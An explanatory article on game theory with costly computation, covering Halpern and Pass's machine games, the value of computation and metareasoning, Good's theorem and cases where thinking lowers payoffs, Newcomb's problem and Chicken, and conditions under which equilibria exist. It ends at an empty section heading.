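# Game theory with costly computation and the negative value of deliberation

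## Games, predictors and the cost of thinking

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends partly on what the others do. Standard game theory assumes that players can carry out any calculation, however long, without a penalty to their payoffs. A smaller literature in economics, computer science and philosophy drops that assumption. In its models, computation carries a penalty, and players choose how much of it to do. Computation, or deliberation, is any internal step of reasoning that can change what an agent believes or does without a new observation of the world. When computation carries a penalty, an agent can clearly do too much of it. Less obviously, in some games an agent does worse by thinking even when there is no penalty.

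### A bet on a prime number

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) begins with a one-player game. The player receives a random odd number, n binary digits long, and can either say whether it is prime or pass. A correct answer pays 2 dollars, a wrong one costs 1,000 dollars, and passing pays 1 dollar. Under standard theory the length of the number makes no difference, because calculation is assumed to be free, so the player should work out the answer and collect the 2 dollars. Halpern and Pass think most people would do that for a short number but pass on a long one, because at some point the cost of finding the answer (buying a powerful enough computer, say) exceeds the extra dollar they would earn.

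Whether the player should guess instead of calculating depends on the guess's expected utility. Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome, measured here in dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines the expected utility of an act as the average of its possible outcomes' utilities, each weighted by its probability. A player who is right with probability r can expect 2r − 1,000(1 − r) dollars from answering, which beats the one dollar for passing only if r is above 1,001/1,002, or about 99.9%. About one in 35 odd numbers of 100 binary digits is prime, so a player who always guesses "not prime" is right 97% of the time but still loses about 27 dollars on average.

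(The example has a loophole at the far end. Primes thin out as numbers grow, and past roughly 2,900 binary digits the blind answer "not prime" is safe enough to beat passing. Pass and Halpern, in *Game Theory with Costly Computation*, a set of slides, use payoffs that close it. There a wrong answer costs 10,000 dollars times n, so the penalty grows as fast as the primes thin out.)

*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) acknowledges that computers test numbers for primality quickly, and asks the reader to imagine a player without one. In its version of the game, a right answer wins 1,000 dollars and a wrong one loses 1,000, which lowers the confidence a player needs to just over 50%. The player can therefore run a quick method that is usually right, and pass if it gives no answer within a short time. So the player chooses how to think as well as whether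 to. Halpern and Pass build their general theory of "machine games" on this idea, with players who choose programs and lose utility for running them.

In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon objected, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, that the "economic man" of traditional theory has a skill in computation that no real organism possesses. Simon proposed to treat limits on computing capacity as constraints on rational choice, just as an animal's top speed limits what it can do. If gathering information is costly, how far to refine it becomes part of the decision. In chess, one of Simon's examples, eight moves by each side in the middle game allow about 10^24 legal continuations. By looking only for clearly won positions and exploring the lines that might lead there, Simon reduced the number to fewer than 100. The phrase "bounded rationality", now attached to this work, came two years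 later, as Giarlotta and Petralia (2024) point out in *Simon's bounded rationality*.

Simon's chess player stops searching after finding a move that is good enough, and so never has to estimate what more information would cost. Models of costly computation include that estimate. In these models, the value of a computation is the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of the computation.

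### Uncertainty that thinking could remove

A player looking at a long number may not know whether it is prime, even though the number itself contains all the information needed to answer the question. *Logical Induction* (2016) distinguishes this kind of ignorance, called logical uncertainty, from empirical uncertainty. Thinking alone can settle whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, but it can't reveal how a tossed coin landed. Until someone does the computation, a probability seems the natural way to express logical uncertainty. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives each possible value of the digit of pi in position 10^100 a probability of about 1/10.

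Standard probability theory does not allow that 1/10. The statistician Leonard Savage, who put expected utility on an axiomatic footing, illustrated the difficulty with a bet that the philosopher Ian Hacking later took up. To comply fully with the theory, someone who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi must compute that digit, even if computing it costs more than the prize. This is because the theory's postulates require an agent to act on every logical consequence of what it knows, and the digit is such a consequence.

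One solution is to let the agent consider mathematically impossible states of the world. Halpern and colleagues include states in which a composite number is prime. This makes it possible to assign a probability of, say, 2/3 to "this number is prime" and then work out whether it is worth finding out. Without these states, the best program for any given number would simply print the right answer and halt, even though the player doesn't know which program that is.

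### Chicken

When there is a second player, the right choice depends on what that player does. A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest expected payoff, given what the others choose. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing strategy alone.

The game of Chicken shows both. Two drivers head toward each other. Each wants to go straight while the other swerves, but if neither swerves, they crash. The table gives the first driver's payoff, then the second's.

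| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **First driver goes straight** | 5, 1 | −5, −5 |

If the other driver swerves, the best response is to go straight and get 5 instead of 3. If the other driver goes straight, the best response is to swerve and get 1 instead of the −5 from a crash. This gives two equilibria, each with one driver going straight and the other swerving. Mutual swerving is not an equilibrium, because either driver could gain 2 by going straight.

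A third equilibrium treats the drivers alike. Each of them picks at random, and the probabilities have to leave the other driver indifferent, because a driver who did better with one of the two moves would simply make that move every time. Suppose the second driver swerves with probability p. The first driver can then expect

- 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p from swerving,
- 5p − 5(1 − p) = 10p − 5 from going straight.

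The two expected payoffs are equal when 8p = 6, so p = 3/4. The same calculation applies to the other driver. In this mixed equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 3/4 and has an expected payoff of 1 + 2(3/4) = 2.5. They crash with probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16.

A driver should go straight if they think the probability that the other will swerve is above 3/4, and swerve if they think it is below. At the equilibrium, each driver believes it is exactly 3/4, so any new evidence about the other's move is enough to settle which choice is better. This gives each driver a motive to think about what the other will do.

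The other obvious motive is to decide before the opponent does. A driver who tears off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window, in full view, can no longer swerve. The opponent now gets 1 by swerving and −5 by going straight, and so swerves. The driver has made a commitment, which is a restriction on one's own later choices that one cannot undo and that others can learn of. By giving up the option to swerve, the driver earns 5 instead of the 2.5 expected in the mixed equilibrium. If the opponent doesn't see the wheel thrown out, or suspects that the driver can still steer, the driver has taken on the risk of a crash for no gain.

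### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem is an extreme case of the guessing in Chicken, where each driver tries to predict what the other will do. Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, introduced it to philosophers and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds 1,000 dollars and an opaque one that holds either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor is an agent that forecasts another's choice and acts on the forecast before the choice is made. Here the predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected the agent to take both. The agent has grounds to believe that the prediction is "almost certainly" correct, but Nozick does not assume that the predictor is infallible.

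The case for taking both boxes is short. The money is in the opaque box or it isn't, and either way both boxes together hold 1,000 dollars more than the opaque one alone. The case for taking one box is also short. Let the predictor be right 99% of the time. Those who take one box then average 990,000 dollars, and those who take both average 11,000. (It doesn't take a very good predictor. With these sums any accuracy above 50.05% puts the one-boxers ahead.)

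Evidential and causal decision theory differ on which probabilities to use when calculating expected utility. An evidential decision theorist uses the probability of each state given the act. Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so the calculation above favours one box. A causal decision theorist considers only what the act can cause. The choice cannot change the prediction, so the probability of the million, whatever it is, is the same for both acts, and taking both boxes has an expected payoff exactly 1,000 dollars higher.

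Causal theorists answer the complaint that one-boxers end up rich by saying that the problem is unusual and rewards irrationality. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they may also hold that it is rational, before the predictor looks, to cultivate a disposition to take one box, even though taking one box is irrational when the moment comes. That disposition would be a commitment much like the missing steering wheel, provided the agent still has it after reasoning in front of the boxes. It is hard to say whether the agent would, since anyone who stops to think can find the argument for taking both boxes, and the thousand dollars are in plain view.

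Two players who think alike, and know it, face a similar difficulty, because each player's choice is evidence of the other's without causing it. The difficulty therefore doesn't require a being with uncanny powers.

### Four ways to lose by thinking

The simplest reason deliberation can have negative value is its cost. In the primality bet, a player who spends 5 dollars' worth of effort to win 2 dollars with a correct answer, instead of taking a sure 1 dollar, ends up 4 dollars worse off.

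Thinking can also go wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a student who is deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he may as well not study. He would have done better without this argument, which ignores the fact that studying raises his chance of passing. The argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem has the same form. Causal theorists accept it for the boxes but reject it for the exam, because studying helps cause the pass, whereas leaving the thousand behind does nothing to cause the million. Faulty reasoning can therefore seem sound to the person doing it. Simon could not rule out that the unconscious makes better decisions than the conscious mind.

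If an agent faces only nature, and reasons correctly and at no cost, a well-known theorem guarantees that free information cannot lower its expected payoff. This guarantee does not hold when other agents are involved.

Other players may respond to an agent's thinking or knowledge. Suppose one driver in Chicken can predict what the other will do, and the other knows this. The other driver can then decide to go straight. The predicting driver foresees this, swerves, and gets 1 instead of the 2.5 from the mixed equilibrium, even though the forecast was free and accurate and swerving was the best response to it. The strategic effect of a computation is the change in an agent's payoff caused by how others respond to the agent's computing or knowing something. It can be negative even when the computation improves the decision itself.

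Finally, learning something can undo a commitment that would otherwise have held. For example, a distant digit of pi might decide which of two traders gets 1,000 dollars, when both would prefer a sure 500 to an even chance of the whole. While neither knows the digit, they gladly shake hands on splitting the money. If both then compute it, the trader it favours has an incentive to break the agreement. Since the digit could have favoured either of them, they again face the gamble they had agreed to avoid. This counts as a loss only when judged from their position before the calculation, because afterwards the lucky trader has nothing to regret.

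## What a computation is worth to a single decision-maker

Comparing the benefit of a computation with its cost requires a measure of the benefit. The simplest case is an agent with no opponents, for whom a computation is useful only if it leads to a better choice. In *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, Halpern and Pass (2011) describe an investor who can buy either a stock or a bond. The bond pays 1 in every state. The stock pays 3 in a good state, which has probability 2/3, and loses 4 in a bad one, which has probability 1/3. The stock's expected payoff is 2/3, so an investor who has to decide at once buys the bond.

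An investor who could find out the state first would buy the stock in the good state and get 3, and buy the bond in the bad state and get 1. That averages 7/3, so finding out is worth 7/3 − 1 = 4/3. The investor would otherwise have bought the bond in both states, so all of the gain comes from the good state, where they switch to the stock and get 2 more.

The arithmetic is the same whether the investor waits for news or works through figures they already have. A calculation that reveals the state is worth doing if it costs less than 4/3. On average, the investor ends up 1/3 better off if it costs 1, but 2/3 worse off if it costs 2, even though the answer is correct and will probably change what they buy.

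### When to stop

Most calculations take many steps, and no single step determines the decision. Russell and Wefald developed a formula for the expected value of one step of search in a game in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) sets out the general form of their idea, in which the value of a computation is the expected improvement in the decision if the agent performs it and then continues in the best possible way, minus the cost of all the computations involved. This definition is awkward to apply because the value of one step depends on later steps the agent hasn't chosen yet.

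Metareasoning is reasoning about which computations to perform and when to stop. Choosing computations well can make up for being much slower. Callaway and colleagues note that in 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue evaluated 200 million positions per second and Garry Kasparov about three, yet Deep Blue won by only 3.5 to 2.5.

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, treat metareasoning as a decision problem of its own, a metalevel decision process. The agent's belief state consists of the results of its computations so far. In each belief state it can either perform another computation or stop. A computation costs a fixed amount c and moves the agent to a new belief state, which depends on the result. Stopping ends the process and pays the expected utility of whichever act then looks best. If N is the number of computations, the best policy maximises the average of

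(expected utility of the act finally chosen) − c × N.

Computation can't gain an agent more than perfect information would, so under the best policy the average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by c, the cost of each computation. For the investor, perfect information is worth 4/3 and each step costs 0.1, so the limit is about 13 steps on average.

The ceiling applies only to the average. Hay and colleagues describe a choice between an act that succeeds half the time and another whose chance of success is equally likely to be one third or two thirds. The agent can simulate the uncertain act as often as it likes, for a small fee each time. Only the difference between simulated successes and failures matters, and at a suitable fee the agent should continue until that difference reaches two. Whenever successes and failures are equal, there is a 4/9 chance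 that they will be equal again after two more simulations. (The paper gives 1/3, but the probability of one success and one failure, in either order, is 2 × 2/3 × 1/3.) The agent then has the same reasons to continue as it did at the start, regardless of what it has already spent. So the best policy sets no fixed limit on the number of simulations, and an unlucky agent that follows it can spend more on a decision than the decision is worth.

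A sensible decision to stop reading can also look like prejudice. Halpern and Pass imagine two people with slightly different initial opinions who read the same evidence in the same order. Reading takes effort, so each stops when confident enough. If the early evidence points one way and the later, stronger evidence points the other, the person who already leaned the first way may stop before reaching the later evidence, while the other reads on and reaches the opposite conclusion.

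### Treating every step as the last

Finding the best policy exactly is usually too hard, so a common shortcut, used by Russell and Wefald, is to value each computation as if the agent had to act immediately after it. According to Callaway and colleagues, this one-step rule is optimal when each computation improves the decision less than the one before. The rule stops too early when a computation is useless alone but useful together with others. Their example is an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. Failing to evacuate a city that the tornado then hits is so harmful that one reassuring simulation may not justify leaving people there, although two or more might.

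The investor can make the same mistake. The stock is the better purchase only if the probability of the good state is above 5/7, or 71.4%. Suppose that a quick calculation costs 0.03 and points to the true state 55% of the time, and that repeated calculations err independently. One favourable result raises the probability of the good state from 66.7% to 71.0%, still below the threshold, and an unfavourable result strengthens the case for the bond. No single calculation can change the purchase, so an investor who follows the one-step rule never starts calculating. But two favourable results raise the probability to 74.9%. An investor who runs a second calculation whenever the first is favourable, and buys the stock if both are, gains about 0.066 on average before subtracting an average calculation cost of about 0.046.

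Hay and colleagues proved that the one-step rule may stop too early but never continues when the best policy would stop. They also proved that stopping is right if the rule would stop now and in every belief state the agent could still reach. In some problems this limits how many computations the best policy can run. When one act has a known success rate and the other's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the best policy runs at most 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, where c is the cost of each simulation. At a cost of 0.01, the limit is 22.

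### Good's theorem

If information is free, a lone agent never lowers its expected utility by getting it before choosing. This result is usually named after the statistician I. J. Good, who published a proof in 1967, but others reached it earlier. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to a neglected argument that Hosiasson published in 1931. Ramsey (1990), in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note written in the 1920s, proves that free knowledge increases expected utility and shows by how much.

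To prove this, suppose the agent can learn which of several results holds. Let P(k) be the probability of result k, and let EU(a | k) be the expected utility of act a given that result.

- An agent that chooses now must pick one act for all results. It gets the maximum over a of Σ P(k) EU(a | k).
- An agent that learns first can pick a different act for each result. It expects Σ P(k) × (the maximum over a of EU(a | k)).

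Let a* be the best act for the agent that chooses now. For every result k, the best act given k is at least as good as a* given k. Averaging over the results, weighted by P(k), shows that learning the result first is at least as good as choosing now. It is strictly better if some result with positive probability makes another act better than a*.

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants to maximise total income. Choosing the best tax regime for each state separately does at least as well as imposing one regime on the whole country. They also stress that the guarantee is about expectations. A free tip on a horse may be wrong, and the person who follows it may lose money.

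Good's proof concerns observations, whereas an agent that only thinks observes nothing new. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, extends the proof to pure thought, provided that the agent trusts the opinions it will end up with. If it supposes that it will eventually give some claim a probability of 80%, it must now give the claim 80% under that supposition. Ulysses lacks this trust because he expects the Sirens' song to convince him that the rocks are harmless, but even supposing that it will, he still thinks them dangerous. So he arranges not to hear the song, and to be unable to act on it if he does.

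### Which premise each harm breaks

The theorem has four premises: learning costs nothing, the agent updates its beliefs soundly, its later choices maximise the same expected utility as before, and the world does not react to its learning. Each of the four ways to lose by thinking violates at least one of these premises.

A computation that costs more than it gains violates the premise that learning is free. Ahmed and Salow count time and lost opportunities as costs, along with money. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives an example of a cost that is easy to overlook. Someone wants to read a crime novel for the suspense and can first read a summary that names the villain. The summary is free, but reading it makes the novel less enjoyable.

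Faulty reasoning violates the premise of sound updating, which Ahmed and Salow argue is more demanding than it seems. They imagine an unmarked clock with a single hand that can point to any of 60 positions. Someone who glances at it can tell the hand's position only to within one place on either side. A bet that the position is odd costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins, and so does a bet that it is even. Without looking, each bet has a 50% chance of winning, so the sensible choice is not to bet. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of these are even, so the person bets on even and loses. The same thing happens at every position, so anyone who takes the free glance is certain to lose 60 cents.

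One objection is that the person should notice that the middle possibility is always the true one. Ahmed and Salow reply that the person can't tell exactly which three positions the glance has left open. It is debatable whether perception works like this, but Good's proof assumes that an agent always knows what it has learned.

The premise that the world does not react to an agent's thinking fails when other agents respond to that thinking, as they do in Chicken when one driver is known to predict the other's move. It fails in a similar way when a predictor foresees whether an agent will look before choosing. It can also fail without a second agent. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and uses it up by lighting it to check.

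A lost commitment breaks the premise about later choices. In Good's proof, the act that looks best after learning a result is also the act the agent would have picked in advance for that case. People's actual preferences don't always work this way, as a well-known puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais shows. In the version that Ahmed and Salow use, a lottery draws one ticket from 100, and people face two separate choices:

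| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First choice: safe option** | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| **First choice: gamble** | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| **Second choice: safer option** | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| **Second choice: gamble** | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Most people prefer the safe million in the first choice and the gamble in the second. Now suppose they can learn, before choosing, whether the ticket is 11 or lower. If it is higher, their decision makes no difference. If it is 11 or lower, the two choices become identical, so someone with consistent preferences must treat them alike. A person who would then gamble has given up the safe million they wanted in the first choice. A person who would then play safe has given up the gamble they wanted in the second. In one of the two cases, therefore, they would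 do better by their present preferences not to find out. (These preferences violate expected utility theory, which is how they escape the theorem. Ahmed and Salow do not take a side on whether they are irrational.)

The two traders who computed the digit of pi are harder to classify. The lucky one departs from their earlier plan, but each trader valued that plan only because it bound the other too. Their loss therefore also depends on how another person reacts.

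### Half the combination to a safe

Free information can be valuable even if it doesn't seem to tell the agent anything about what it wants to know. In another example from Halpern and Pass, a safe contains a secret number between 1 and 1,000, and learning the number is worth a million dollars. The safe's combination has 40 binary digits, and someone offers to reveal the first 20. Those digits reduce the search from 2^40 combinations, about a trillion, to 2^20, about a million. The standard calculation gives the offer a value of zero because all 1,000 numbers remain equally likely, and it would give even the complete combination a value of zero for the same reason.

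Halpern and Pass solve this by letting the agent choose a program instead of an act. They expand the states of the world to include each program's output and running time, since the agent may not know either. The value of computational information is the expected utility of the best program the agent could choose with the information, minus that of the best program it could choose without it. If the agent has time for 2^20 attempts, its chance of opening the safe without the hint is about one in a million, which is worth about 95 cents. With the hint it is sure to succeed, so the hint is worth almost the whole million.

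The same method can measure the value of an algorithm. Suppose the primality bet now uses numbers below 2^40, with a payoff of 10 for a correct answer and 1 for passing. If primes and non-primes are equally likely and the agent has no good test, learning a fast and reliable one is worth close to 9. If the number is drawn uniformly at random, the test is worth very little, because always answering "not prime" earns almost as much as using it.

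Costly computation can also make information less valuable. Halpern and Pass describe an agent who wins 100 for correctly guessing a number between 1 and 100. An informant will reveal the number if the agent can factor the product of two large primes. If computation were free, this offer would raise the agent's expected winnings from 1 to 100. When factoring is costly, the offer may be worth nothing.

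### Deciding how to decide

Working out how long to think also takes thinking. In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, Lipman (1991) describes an agent choosing between 100 dollars and a bet that pays 200 dollars if a certain 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. The agent could test the number, but may not know how long that will take. It could buy a book of algorithms to find out, but may not know whether the book is worth reading. If agents choose acts imperfectly because choosing well takes effort, it seems arbitrary to assume that they choose perfectly among ways of choosing.

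Lipman replies by building a list of the agent's options in stages. The list begins with the acts, then adds every procedure for reducing the agent's uncertainty about them, then every procedure for reducing its uncertainty about those procedures, and so on. Infinitely many stages may not be enough, because a procedure that draws on all of them would not appear in any of them. Lipman proves that the list stops growing if the construction continues far enough beyond that point. The list then contains every way the agent could improve its view of its options, so the agent only has to pick the option that looks best. The agent does not have to go through these stages, which are the theorist's way of describing its situation.

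Lipman's result answers the charge of inconsistency, but it is little help to someone who wants to know when to stop thinking. The proof doesn't show how to construct the list for a given problem, and it takes the agent's first impressions as given, so an agent with a wildly wrong idea of how long a calculation will take still counts as choosing optimally.

Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, notes that for a broad class of problems, perfect metareasoning is harder than solving the original problem perfectly. An agent that already reasons well may therefore do better with no metareasoning than with perfect metareasoning, though Sezener expects that a modest amount can beat both.

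Russell and Wefald showed that the one-step rule is "untenable in general", but their Othello program, which used the rule, soundly beat one that used standard alpha-beta search. Both programs evaluated positions in the same way, but theirs examined far fewer of them.

An agent can also learn when to stop computing. The true value of a computation lies between its one-step value and the value of perfect information, so Callaway and colleagues had a program learn how to weight these two estimates against the computation's cost. In one test, the program had to predict which of two outcomes would occur and could first gather up to 29 pieces of evidence, each at a cost. The learned policy scored at most 5.2% below the best possible policy and averaged 20% above the one-step rule. Learning the weights took 1.25 million practice rounds, which makes sense only for an agent that will face the same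 kind of problem many times.

People can learn such policies too. In *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning*, Consul, Heindrich and colleagues (2021) used a task in which participants pay to reveal rewards on a map, one click at a time, and then choose a route. The score is the reward along the route minus the cost of the clicks. A computer searched for high-scoring strategies, and people who learned them made better decisions on problems that required planning up to eight steps ahead.

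Scores like this one apply to a whole strategy, including the steps used to decide when to stop. Skyrms gives a reason to judge whole strategies. Suppose that more free information is always available and the agent can always postpone its choice. Good's theorem seems to justify each delay, but an agent that always delays never acts. The theorem doesn't cover this strategy because it only compares choosing now with choosing later.

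Halpern and Pass also evaluate whole programs, and penalize each program for every step it runs. But the agent still has to choose a program, and they acknowledge that estimating how likely a program is to finish in time or give the right answer also takes computation. Their framework can add a penalty for programs that are hard to find, but it still doesn't penalize the agent for comparing the programs with all their penalties included.

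## Machine games: choosing a program and paying to run it

When each agent's own thinking reduces its payoff, its best program depends on which programs the others run. Economists first studied this with finite automata, simple machines that move between a fixed number of internal states. In 1985 Abraham Neyman limited how complex a player's automaton could be. A year later Ariel Rubinstein let players choose any automaton but counted its states against them. *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* (2026) continues this line of work.

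Halpern and Pass replace the automaton with a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. They can then reduce a player's payoff according to the work a program does on a particular input, as well as the program's size. The input matters because the same program may finish at once on one input and run for years on another.

### The parts of a machine game

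A Bayesian machine game (Bayesian because players may have private information) consists of

- **players**, numbered 1 to m;
- **machines**, the set of programs that players may choose from;
- **types**, one for each player and one for nature, with a probability distribution over them that everyone knows. A player's type is the player's private information, written as a string of 0s and 1s. Nature's type covers facts that no player sees, such as how long a program really takes;
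- a **complexity function** for each player, which assigns a whole number to a program, its input and the random bits it reads. The number can stand for running time, memory, the length of the program or the trouble of switching away from a familiar one;
- a **utility function** for each player, u(t, a, c), which depends on everyone's types t, actions a and complexities c.

The players choose their programs, and nature draws the types. Each program reads its player's type, tosses coins if it needs to, and prints a string, which is the player's action. In most examples a player's utility is the payoff from the actions minus a penalty for complexity, but the definition allows much more. Because c includes the opponents' complexities, a game can reward a player for being faster than the others. On the quiz show Jeopardy, for example, a contestant who thinks longer is more likely to be right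 but may not buzz in first.

A player's expected utility U is the average of u over all types and coin tosses. A list of programs is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player and every allowed program M′,

U(player's own program, others' programs) ≥ U(M′, others' programs).

In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by switching strategies. Game theorists often accept this as good enough, reasoning that nobody would bother to switch for a tiny gain. A machine game can include the cost of switching in the payoffs. If that cost is slightly more than ε, the ε-equilibrium becomes an exact one.

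### Rock-paper-scissors when randomising is costly

John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if players can randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability 1/3. Halpern and Pass add a charge for complexity, which is 1 for a program that always makes the same move and 2 for one that randomises. The game then has no equilibrium, as the following steps show.

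1. Suppose there is an equilibrium in which the first player's program randomises. Before the charge, its expected payoff is a weighted average of what rock, paper and scissors would each earn against the second player's program. At least one of those moves earns as much as the average. A program that always makes that move does at least as well and saves 1, so the first player would switch.
2. The same is true of the second player, so both programs must make a fixed move.
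3. If one fixed move beats the other, the loser would switch to the move that beats the winner's. If the two moves are the same, either player would switch to the one that beats it.

Any extra charge for randomising has this effect, however small. (Halpern and Pass (2019), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games*, repeat the argument for a small charge, but have the player respond to the opponent's likeliest move, which isn't always the best fixed reply. Against an opponent who plays rock 40% of the time, scissors 39% and paper 21%, paper earns 0.01 and rock earns 0.18. The proof still works with the best fixed reply.)

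Making some computation free doesn't restore the equilibrium, even if the allowance is large. Suppose the first 10,000 steps are free and later ones are not. With a fair coin, no program can choose rock with a probability of exactly 1/3 within a fixed number of steps. In T steps it can toss the coin at most T times, and T tosses have 2^T equally likely results. If m of these lead to rock, the probability of rock is m/2^T, which is never 1/3 because 2^T is not divisible by 3. A program can choose each move with a probability of exactly 1/3 by tossing the coin twice, playing rock on two heads, paper on heads then tails, and scissors on tails then heads, and starting again on two tails. But this method has no maximum running time, so it sometimes goes past the free steps.

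In an equilibrium, neither program would ever exceed its allowance of steps, because some fixed move is always a best response and takes almost no time to print. Computation would then cost nothing, so the programs would have to form an equilibrium of ordinary rock-paper-scissors, which requires playing each move with probability exactly 1/3.

In practice this failure hardly matters. Halpern and Pass suggest tossing the coin up to 10,000 times and playing rock if every toss comes up tails. An opponent who exploits the slight bias by always playing paper gains only 2^−10,000 per game. The flat charge is a more serious problem, because when two players randomise evenly, either could avoid the whole charge by switching to a fixed move.

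People find it hard to randomise. Walker and Wooders found that professional tennis players switch between serving left and right too often for their serves to be random. Halpern and Pass show that imperfect randomness can be part of an equilibrium if detecting the pattern is costly too. In their model, the server uses a pseudorandom generator to stretch a few coin tosses into a long sequence that is almost impossible to predict without a lot of computation. The receiver doesn't try to predict the serves because the slight advantage isn't worth the effort. This explains how receivers can leave imperfect randomness unexploited, but not why servers switch too often.

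### When an equilibrium is certain to exist

Halpern and Pass prove two existence theorems. Both assume finitely many types and a computable game, meaning that a program can calculate every probability and utility to any desired accuracy.

The first theorem is that an equilibrium exists if computation is free and the length of programs' output is limited, which leaves finitely many actions. This goes beyond Nash's theorem because a program has to be able to play the equilibrium, and in some games every equilibrium involves irrational probabilities. Halpern and Pass write the conditions for an equilibrium as polynomial inequalities and use a theorem of Alfred Tarski's to show that if the inequalities have any solution, they have one in numbers that a program can compute. The program then generates random binary digits until they determine its move. It almost surely finishes, but there may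 be no limit on how long it takes, which is why the theorem needs computation to be free.

The second theorem allows programs to be costly. Each player has a finite set of programs that don't randomise, and may toss coins to pick one, without looking at their type, and then run it. An equilibrium exists if picking is free and the only cost is that of running the chosen program. The proof treats each program as a move in an ordinary finite game, subtracts its running cost from the payoffs, and applies Nash's theorem. Therefore the cost of randomising, not the cost of computation in general, prevents an equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors.

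The assumption that randomisation is free is easier to accept on Robert Aumann's interpretation of mixed strategies, in which each player makes a definite choice and the probabilities describe what the others believe about it. Since no player actually randomises, there is no computational cost of randomising to include.

### Limits on running time

Games between players with a fixed number of steps can also lack a Nash equilibrium, even if computation is otherwise free. *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players* (Halpern, Pass and Reichman, 2018) describes a two-phase game in which each player has T steps in total. In the first phase, each prints a 0 or a 1, and one player wins if the digits match while the other wins if they differ. In the second phase, they use their remaining steps to print as many characters as possible, and whoever prints more gets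 a bonus.

Generating a random digit takes at least one step. A player who randomises could instead print the best fixed digit, do no worse in the first phase, and have another step for the second phase, where a single character can decide the winner. But if neither player randomises, whoever loses the first phase would change digits. So there is no equilibrium, even if the set of allowed programs is finite. In ordinary games, any mixture of best responses is also a best response, but here it may not be, because mixing takes up a step.

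Their other example is an arms race based on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. For each n, the two players receive the same list of about log n puzzles, each requiring them to reverse such a function, and compete to solve more. Solving the i-th puzzle by trying every possibility takes about n^i steps. Each player must choose a program whose running time is at most some power of n, but the player can choose any power. (Cryptographers often restrict players to such programs, as *Pseudo-Equilibria* (2025) does.) If strong enough one-way functions exist, then for any program, another with a sufficiently higher power solves more puzzles, so no program is a best response and the game has no equilibrium, not even an approximate one. Halpern and colleagues compare this to Bitcoin mining, where competitors keep building more sophisticated machines. With no limit on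 running time, the game would have a simple equilibrium in which both players solve every puzzle.

### Payoffs that shrink with running time

Under a strict deadline, a program that takes 101 seconds can earn a much lower payoff than one that takes 100. In *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, Fortnow and Santhanam (2009) avoid this sudden drop by multiplying a player's payoff by (1 − δ)^t, where t is the number of steps the player's program takes and δ is the player's discount rate per step. A faster computer has a lower δ because each step takes less time. If a payoff loses half its value every second, δ is roughly one in a million for a computer that performs a million steps per second and roughly one in a trillion at a trillion steps per second.

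Fortnow and Santhanam apply this to a game in which each player names a whole number. The player with the larger number gets 100, and equal numbers get 50 each. Without discounting, the game has no equilibrium, because a player can always name a larger number. With discounting it has one, but both players spend so long writing enormous numbers that their payoffs fall to 0. If both had written 1 and stopped, they would have received almost 50 each. Faster computers don't help, because the players use them to write longer numbers. In the limit as both discount rates approach zero, every equilibrium of the kind they study still gives both players 0.

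In a uniform equilibrium, no player gains in the limit, as the discount rates fall, by switching to a program that does not vary with those rates. Every Nash equilibrium of a finite game has a corresponding uniform equilibrium with the same payoffs in the limit. Rock-paper-scissors therefore keeps its equilibrium, after a constant is added to make the payoffs positive, as the model requires. The delay from tossing coins reduces payoffs less and less as the rates fall, whereas Halpern and Pass's penalty for randomising stays the same. If each player has infinitely many moves that a program can list, a uniform equilibrium still exists as long as the payoffs are bounded and computable. Without a bound, even approximate equilibria can fail to exist, for example if a player who names the number i receives 2^i.

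Discounting also explains why someone might refuse to start a calculation. In the factoring game, one player sends a number and the other tries to factor it. The winner gets 2 and the loser gets 1. If computation is free, the second player always wins. Fortnow and Santhanam let the second player be more patient than the first, but only by a polynomial factor. If factoring is easy on average, the second player wins in every uniform equilibrium. If it is hard on average, there is a uniform equilibrium in which the first player sends a long random number and the second gives up at once, accepting 1. There is also an equilibrium in which the first player sends the number 2 and loses. Fortnow and Santhanam expect the first player to choose the equilibrium more favourable to that player, who moves first.

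### Best on average, but not for this input

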